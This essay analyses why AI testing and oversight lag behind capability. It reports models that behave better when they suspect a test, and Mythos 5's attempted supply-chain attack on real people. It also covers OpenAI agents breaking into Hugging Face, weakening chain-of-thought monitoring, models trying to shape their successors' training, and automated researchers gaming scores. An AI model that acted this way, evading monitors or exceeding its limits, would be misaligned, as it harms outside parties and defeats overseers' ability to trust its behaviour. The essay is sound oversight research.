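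Some tests are still hard enough to measure improvement between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on Hard challenges, up from 17%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks at least once in a simpler, self-contained set. Tests built around real systems seem to stay useful for longer, partly because people have already tried to secure those systems.

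Harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber benchmark based on serious flaws nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would be faster, but it would mean testing on systems whose owners had not agreed to it.

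### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

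A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test. The misbehaviour that testers see is then

observed rate = a × rate when suspicious + (1 − a) × rate when not

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers who run 1,000 cases will see about two incidents, a rate of 0.2%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be 5%, which is 25 times as high.

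Those rates are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. A model can consider that something might be a test without being sure of it, and a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested gives reliable results even if it recognises every test. Anthropic asks Claude to be consistent in this way in its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of transcripts passed the threshold for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This share is more worrying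 than the 96% because it concerns choices, not just passing thoughts. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model might have become more careful, or less careful because it thought nothing was at stake.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something that other people's software depends on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends that testers take bad behaviour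 seriously even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than visible misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents and would probably have noticed something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it.

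More realistic tests would help, but they take time to make, and a model can still recognise them from small details, such as inconsistent data or a tool that responds oddly. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (isolated test systems) had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. These methods depend less on a single set of tests, though a model may recognise an auditing agent too.

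### When the next model arrives first

Some questions take longer to answer than a model stays current. The investigation of Mythos 5's attempted attack came out on 23 October, about three months after the incident and seventeen days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. METR's investigation of a breach of the company Hugging Face came out on 26 August, eight days before OpenAI released Astra.

How much value such findings lose depends on their subject. A measurement of how often Mythos 5 attacks has little use once most people have moved to a newer model, unless someone repeats it on the newer one. The finding that models invent reasons to treat real people as simulated will likely stay useful longer, because Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in models from several developers. Their simulations can also be used to test later models. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra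 carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A late result can't inform the decision to release the model it describes, but it can still help companies that use the model and people designing the next test. AISI's report on Zero Energy came two weeks too late to inform the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months too late for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have seen some results earlier.

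### When the testing itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This happened while OpenAI was testing the models, partly to find out whether they were safe, so the testing itself harmed another company. OpenAI later said that Astra, which had not yet been released, was not involved.

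Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable, misaligned model could already cause harm during training or the developer's own tests. He wants outside testing to start during training. METR had made a similar point about GPT-5, saying that developers would ideally assess the risks of further development before or during training, using the details of their plans.

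Earlier testing would also relieve some of the time pressure. Testers could follow a model for months, start on new tests when its abilities began to outgrow the old ones, and give the developer time to fix problems. They could also strengthen the sandbox before the model could escape.

But findings about an unfinished model may not apply to the finished one. SecureBio found the low refusal rate in one early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI changed it within a week. Testers would still need to repeat their most important tests on the final model. Testing during training also requires much deeper access to a developer's systems and secrets. So far, most outside testing depends on access that developers give voluntarily, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with them as a result. Governments could require developers to give more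 access.

Testers who start earlier still face the containment problem, because they have to let the model try dangerous things to find out whether it can do them. AISI changed the security of its test systems after its July incident and acknowledged in October that work remained. Chan thinks that better sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

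### The case for smaller, more frequent releases

Faster releases may also make each one easier to assess. If a new model differs only slightly from one that testers know well, they can focus on the differences and are more likely to trace the cause of a problem. The developer can also go back to the previous version without giving up much.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 built on its assessment of GPT-5 three months earlier. In that assessment, METR had also concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to pose a risk through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and spreading. It therefore only had to check that the new model was a small improvement of this kind. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and OpenAI had made no changes to its design or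 training incentives that METR thought critical to these risks. After two weeks, METR judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement".

This approach works only while models' capabilities are well below dangerous levels. Seven months after that evaluation, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol. Because small updates add up, testers also need to compare each model with the last one they fully evaluated, not the last one the developer released.

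Each release also takes a fixed amount of testing time, because testers have to get access, set up the model and check that its safeguards still work. Suppose this work takes five days, and each unit of new capability adds one day of testing. A single release with 20 units of new capability then takes 25 days to test, while ten releases with two units each take 70 days in total. Smaller releases save testing time overall only if the fixed time is very short or if testers can safely skip some releases.

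AI could greatly reduce the fixed amount of work needed to test each release. It can run standard tests, review transcripts and search for jailbreaks, and AISI has released a tool that automatically stops a test once further runs would add little. Skipping tests for some releases is riskier than automating them. SecureBio found no distinct increase in biological capability between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a tester looking only at capability might have skipped the update. That tester would have missed the early version's failure to refuse dangerous requests, which SecureBio found within five days using a benchmark it already had. Automated testing is most useful for updates like this one, where a suitable test already exists. For Astra's cyber abilities, AISI had to build a new test, which took five months.

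## Supervising research that AI carries out

During internal deployment, a new model may write training code, choose data and help test the model that will replace it. Tests that finish just before release come too late to prevent mistakes in that work, so someone has to supervise the model while it works.

### Why the risk begins before release

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, and that fast progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of one such risk, misalignment in the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

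These agents have access to a company's code and machines, and they often do more than their supervisors can follow. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Checking every fix as carefully as a colleague's would have used up much of the time saved. Another employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

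### How a fault could pass to the next model

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. If a model with that habit helps pick training examples for its successor, it might keep answers that only appear to solve the problem, and the successor would learn from them. If it also helps grade the successor, it might accept the same false solutions.

Nobody has shown this whole sequence happening, but there is evidence for parts of it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. So one model's output can change a safety-relevant property of another, even if neither model intends it.

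A model might also deliberately try to influence its successors. OpenAI found that an internal model, during reinforcement learning, sometimes reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its output to be left out of training. In others it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead with the behaviour anyway. A change in a later model would be much stronger evidence of influence than these examples, which concern the model's reasoning.

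| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Testers miss a fault in a model | Shown: Mythos 5 tried to attack real people weeks after its release |
| The model works on its successor | Shown: Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, though some of that code is for products |
| Its work changes how the successor behaves | Shown for control over written reasoning |
| The change carries a serious fault, and reviewers miss it | Plausible, not shown |
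| Tests of the successor miss the fault too | Plausible, not shown |
| Faults build up over several generations | Conjecture |

The last step, in which models build their successors, is the most worrying. Anthropic says today's rare cases of misalignment could compound during this step, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It says models could instead be aligned and capable enough to find safety solutions people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they can't. Anthropic is less certain about which will happen than about almost anything else in its forecast.

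Whether faults compound depends on how many each old fault causes in the next model. Call that number k:

faults in the next model = new faults + k × faults in this model

Suppose each model brings ten new faults of its own. The total levels off if k is below 1 and otherwise keeps growing. If k is 0.5, the total goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and levels off at 20. If k is 1.2, it goes from 10 to 22 to 36 to 54 and continues to rise.

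A shorter generation interval can raise k above 1. Suppose staff find half of the remaining faults every three months and can undo any damage those faults caused, while each fault they miss causes three in the successor. With six months between generations, a quarter of the faults survive and k is 0.75. With three months, half survive and k is 1.5. If AI tools let staff find faults twice as fast, k returns to 0.75. These numbers are invented, and the true value of k is unknown. It could be close to zero if most faults are harmless to later models.

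### More code than people can read

Code review is the most obvious place to catch a fault before it spreads. As human reviewers at Anthropic fell behind, the company added an automated one. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the shared codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

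That is a useful gain, because all of those bugs had got past the checks at the time. But the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. The test covered bugs that had caused a noticeable incident in a consumer product, so it doesn't measure how well Claude spots subtle errors in training code. Much of the old code was probably written by people, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code by another copy of Claude, since both could misunderstand the same thing.

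The best figures on how rising output affects review come from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer, and the company met it in ten months.

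| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He and colleagues estimate its effect at between 1.5x and the full 2.09x. The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

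Automated review can make each change safer even as the total number of missed faults rises. Suppose that a human reviewer who writes comments catches 60% of faults, one who approves without comment catches none, and an AI reviewer catches a third of the rest. With the coverage in the table, the share of faults missed falls from 72% to 63%. But there are 3.1 times as many changes, so if each is as likely as before to contain a fault, about 2.7 times as many faults are missed.

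Under the same assumptions, the result is worse for faults that AI reviewers can't see at all, with the share that gets through rising from 77% to 87% and the total rising 3.5-fold. These faults matter most for the next generation, because an AI model that doesn't recognise a mistake may both make it and approve it.

### What reverted changes can reveal

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. If AI had been filling the codebase with obviously broken code, this share should have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both findings are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

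Revert rates are a much poorer measure of subtle faults than of obvious ones. Before anyone reverts a change, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. A faulty payment page leads to complaints within hours, but an error in a data filter might remove slightly the wrong texts from a model's training set, and the training run would still finish normally. Staff might notice the effect months later, or blame it on something else.

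Less human review could keep the number of reverts low, because fewer people read the code closely enough to find its problems. A steady revert rate can therefore mean that quality held up, or that quality and detection both got worse.

Growth in the number of changes also hides problems that surface later. Suppose 2% of changes turn out to be faulty and developers revert them after three months. If a company makes 100 changes in one month and 200 in the month when the faulty ones are reverted, the two reverts equal only 1% of the later month's changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that growth can dilute revert rates in this way, and that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, but it's unclear from the data whether the bugs were old or new.

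A developer could measure detection more directly by planting harmless, known faults and counting how many its reviewers find. It could also have people and AI review the same changes separately. If people find 30 faults, AI finds 24 and 12 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two lists contain 42 different faults, so about 18 remain unfound. This estimate assumes that people and AI find faults independently. If both mostly find the same easy ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low.

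### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Supervisors can also watch the agent as it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A second model usually reads the agent's actions and chain of thought and blocks or reports anything suspicious.

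The chain of thought is especially useful for supervising research, where the actions alone are often ambiguous. An agent may drop a batch of training data because it found duplicates, by mistake, or to get a particular result. The chain of thought may show which, as long as the agent needs to write its reasoning down.

Models need to write out their reasoning less and less. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked without writing anything down and solved maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and maths problems have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to planning a research project. But a step that takes a student 40 minutes is long enough to contain a decision that a supervisor would want to see.

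AISI also found that recent models are better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so throughout very long chains of reasoning. It did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In May 2026, AISI had predicted that oversight would erode in ways like these. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

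OpenAI's view changed over a similar period. In March it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which found that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning, a result OpenAI considered reassuring. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase that control.

The same study links the decline in visible reasoning to better pretraining. Base models that predict text more accurately can do more without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes add to the effect. OpenAI measures models' ability without written reasoning and their control over written reasoning. It calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought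 monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of a strong correlation and urges all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

OpenAI's pretraining has sped up sharply since early 2026, so the improvement that makes its models more useful for research may also be making that research harder to supervise. Monitorability is a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. The company can monitor its models' actions and internal activity, but it has also relied on their chain of thought.

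Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They use mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer:

mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

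If there are eight equally likely answers, the uncertainty is three bits. If the reasoning narrows them to two, one bit remains, so the mutual information is two bits.

The extra training improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been damaged. However, a chain of thought that only stated the answer would score perfectly on this measure without explaining how the model reached it. A developer would also have to repeat the training for each new model and check that it had worked.

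### Evaluators with an employee's access

Outsiders can't supervise internal research by testing finished models. METR (2026) had ten working days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to get such access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some details would help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see the private information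 and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

METR's stay shows what internal access can add. In May, while working on an earlier risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a possible large speedup in research before full automation. By autumn, its staff could look for that speedup in internal records, question the people doing the work, and compare the public risk report with the private one. They concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

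METR was studying the pace of research, so its stay at the company did not test whether an embedded evaluator would notice a fault that Claude had put into training code. METR's small team could read only a tiny fraction of that code anyway. It could do more by checking the company's own supervision, for example by planting faults to see whether they are caught, or by choosing at random which changes get a thorough human review.

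Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose this and to say whether important findings depended on the missing material. That right prevents a company from presenting a heavily edited report as complete. Readers still can't check the conclusions, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so Cotra thinks evaluators should focus on producing evidence. Published evidence lets other developers copy safety methods that work, brings in scientists who don't profit from going faster, and makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly with the company. The same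 standard would apply to METR, where Cotra works.

Cotra wants competitors to learn from such reports, but Anthropic made redactions to keep them from learning too much. These aims conflict over training methods and research plans. The conflict is much weaker for evidence about supervision, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, because that evidence would do little to help a competitor build a stronger model.

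Like testers of finished models, embedded evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out holding shares in the company, but an evaluator that wants to return next year still has a reason to avoid a serious conflict with the company.

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposes a law on frontier AI that would include embedded evaluators as one of its five elements. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. But unless the law also limited redactions, a company could still let evaluators see everything and stop them from publishing most of it.

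## Whether safety research speeds up too

AI can speed up safety research as well as the research that makes models more capable. Suppose capability research becomes a times as fast, safety research becomes b times as fast, and the generation interval shrinks in line with capability research. The amount of safety work per generation then changes by a factor of

b / a

If model generations arrive three times as fast and safety research goes 1.5 times as fast, each generation gets half as much safety work as before. A developer that used to have twelve months between generations would have four, and in those four months it would do safety work that used to take six.

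METR estimates that *a* is about 1.9 at Anthropic. *b* is harder to measure because safety research has no overall score comparable to the capability index METR used.

A developer can also raise b by moving people, agents and computing power to safety. If AI makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive and the developer doubles their resources, b could reach 3. That assumes twice the resources produce twice the work, which depends on the kind of work.

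### What AI can and can't hurry

| Kind of safety work | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a clear score | Training a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes | Computing power, and whether the score can be trusted |
| Tasks that need conceptual judgement | Deciding what honesty tests reveal about a model smarter than its testers | People's ability to recognise a good answer |
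| Tasks that need a model that doesn't exist yet | Checking that a monitor works on the next generation | The date the model becomes available |
| Tasks that need elapsed time | Watching how agents behave on projects that last for days | The length of the project |

A single safety project can include some work that AI speeds up and some that it can't. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for each serious flaw. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The search for jailbreaks has a clear score, so AI could do much of it. But the comparison used bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, and more AI labour could not have shortened that wait.

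An impressive AI result on a scored task may have little effect on b, because the kinds of work that AI speeds up less can keep b low. In an invented example, scored tasks take 30% of safety researchers' time, judgement takes 40%, and the other two kinds of work take 30% between them. AI makes scored tasks ten times as fast and judgement 1.5 times as fast, but doesn't speed up the rest. If every generation needs the same mix of work, Amdahl's law gives a b of about 1.7. Making scored tasks instant would raise b only to 1.8, while making judgement three times as fast would raise it to 2.2.

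### Work that has to happen in order

Parallel research consists of tasks that can run at the same time, such as testing fifty versions of a training method. In serial research, each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, a team might have to discover a new kind of deception, find its cause, design a fix, and then see how the fix fails.

If each step takes two months, a developer can fit six into a one-year generation interval, but only two if the interval shrinks to four months. A thousand extra agents could try many versions of each step and make it more likely to succeed, but there would still be time for only two steps. To fit six steps into four months, the developer would have to shorten each one to about three weeks.

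Anthropic has experimented with "automated alignment researchers", agents that do safety research with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, suggests that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That would hold for work that can be done in parallel, but a later experiment suggests that agents do better when they can build on earlier results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) removed the forum where five agents shared their findings, and the agents' improvement on one problem fell from 23.3% of the possible maximum to 17.1%. They ran each condition only once, so the difference could be partly chance.

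Agents can make many attempts quickly when experiments are short. In most of that study, each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip. Chen and colleagues warn that harder problems may show up only after a model has worked as an agent for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. If each attempt took a week to test, fifty attempts in a row would take almost a year. Running all fifty at once would take a week, but agents couldn't use the results of one attempt to improve the next.

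### A weak model supervising a stronger one

The best-known of these experiments concerns how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published on 14 April, describes a small-scale version of the problem. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers measure how far the student outperforms its teacher:

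performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

The teacher in the experiment was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 each.

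People chose the problem and the scoring, and gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as looking at the model's internal workings. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found. Without different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. A fixed workflow also hurt their performance, because it kept them from trying small experiments before committing to large ones.

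The comparison was not entirely fair, because the agents worked far more hours and could submit unlimited answers for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the final test more like a practice test. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others changed their answer to one test question at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

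Results on other tasks are better evidence that the agents had learned something useful. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, where the human result was about half that. Their second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding performance worse.

One of the methods also produced no measurable improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems; the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had recovered 78% of the gap, compared with the record of 97%. The researchers tried only one method and used a simple way of reading the larger model's preferences, so a more careful attempt might have worked. Still, if people have to spend months adapting each discovery to a frontier model, AI has sped up safety research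 by much less than the five-day result suggests.

### From one problem to ten

In their August study, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could do more practical safety work. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

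For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is some evidence that methods found on small models can still work on larger ones, though frontier models are much larger than any of the models tested.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. A fairer comparison would let the researchers run experiments too. Agents that started from the human proposals did no better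 than agents that chose their own direction, so a human idea may add little on problems like these.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a production model, where the April method had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 had to design training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety score and a perfect one. All of Anthropic's alignment training had closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8. The agent's solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

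This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can help align a more capable successor, but the gap between 65% and 72% may be wider in practice than it is on this measure. The early version had already received some alignment-related training. The agent also optimised its data against the same automated audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. The audit covered only ten known problems, and a new model may have others.

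For tasks like these, b could be far above 3. The slow part is then deciding what to measure and building tests that agents can't cheat. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. The study reported no methods from those attempts. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss agents that do.

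### Errors that nobody catches

Much of alignment research can't be scored reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that even honest AI systems doing this research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge.

Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful if it had the chance, which they can't safely test directly. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results mean for the model they care about.

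A wrong conclusion in alignment research could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Researchers in other fields also make bad judgements, but later experiments often expose them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested.

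Evidence from many AI-written papers may be weaker than it looks, because the same model may have made the same mistake in all of them. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe rather than scheming, and that a developer initially thought the two equally likely. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case they provide no evidence even if each reports its results correctly. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or fifty times as high.

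A count of safety results can overstate how much AI speeds up safety research. If AI triples the number of results while the share that is sound falls from 90% to 60%, the number of sound results only doubles. Reviewers also have three times as much to read and may not know which results to discard.

AI might eventually help with this too. Anthropic chose the weak-supervision problem partly because a general solution could help train agents to judge work that people can't easily score. Other approaches break a difficult judgement into smaller ones, or have two models debate it before a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues support research on such methods, but point out that some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgement, and that existing methods don't handle shared errors well when they combine the answers.

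### How long a safety method lasts

A safety method may stop working when models change. If a method works for four generations, it lasts four years when generations are a year apart, but only sixteen months when they are four months apart. Safety researchers would then have to replace it three times as often just to keep a working method in place.

Chain-of-thought monitoring shows how quickly a safety method can become less reliable. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, released in September 2024, partly so that nobody would have a reason to train it to look good. Two years later, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says the company can rely on monitoring less and less. One reason Pachocki gives is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. Another is that their reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise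 those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

Alignment training has similar problems. One common approach rewards a model for following written principles, but the model may not apply them in situations the training didn't cover. Pachocki's example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. Another approach uses training text to encourage generally good behaviour, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to adjust its good intentions to fit the goal.

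Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in particular contexts. If training doesn't carry over reliably between situations in the same model, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to a new generation.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have already changed their plans. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey says it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within six to eighteen months, including tools that look for misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. Two reasons are the decline in visible reasoning and the need to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. Google DeepMind's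 team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These teams may have chosen well, since a tool that works on today's models is better than a theory that arrives too late. But the tool may need rebuilding for the next family of models, whereas a complete account of how models work might have applied to many generations. Faster progress in capability can therefore lead researchers to choose short projects even when the problem needs a long one.

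### The case for relying on AI to do the work

For years, companies have planned to automate alignment research. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discusses OpenAI's plan to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says that in September 2026 it reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

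The best argument for this approach is that better safety research may require stronger models. Pachocki says OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have generally been closely tied to overall AI progress. For instance, monitoring the chain of thought became possible only with reasoning models. Pachocki also doubts that people will soon develop a satisfactory theory of how AI training generalises, at least without help from more powerful AI. If so, a year of research on today's models may be worth less than a few months with better ones.

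An early automated researcher would also only have to help make the next, slightly more capable model safe, rather than solve alignment for a superintelligence. That model could then help with the one after. With AI, companies could also put much more labour into safety than they could by hiring people. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If a company gave most of that labour to safety, b could exceed a even if AI were somewhat worse at safety research than at capability research.

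But much of the work still needs people. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. It also found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced. The company says it can't assume that safety will keep pace. Pachocki thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

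Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the argument circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. Each model could in principle reduce more risk than it adds, so the argument isn't necessarily wrong. But it requires the company to show at each step that the current model is safe enough to trust with research on the next, and Bowkis and colleagues think people may get those judgements wrong.

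### The case for taking many years

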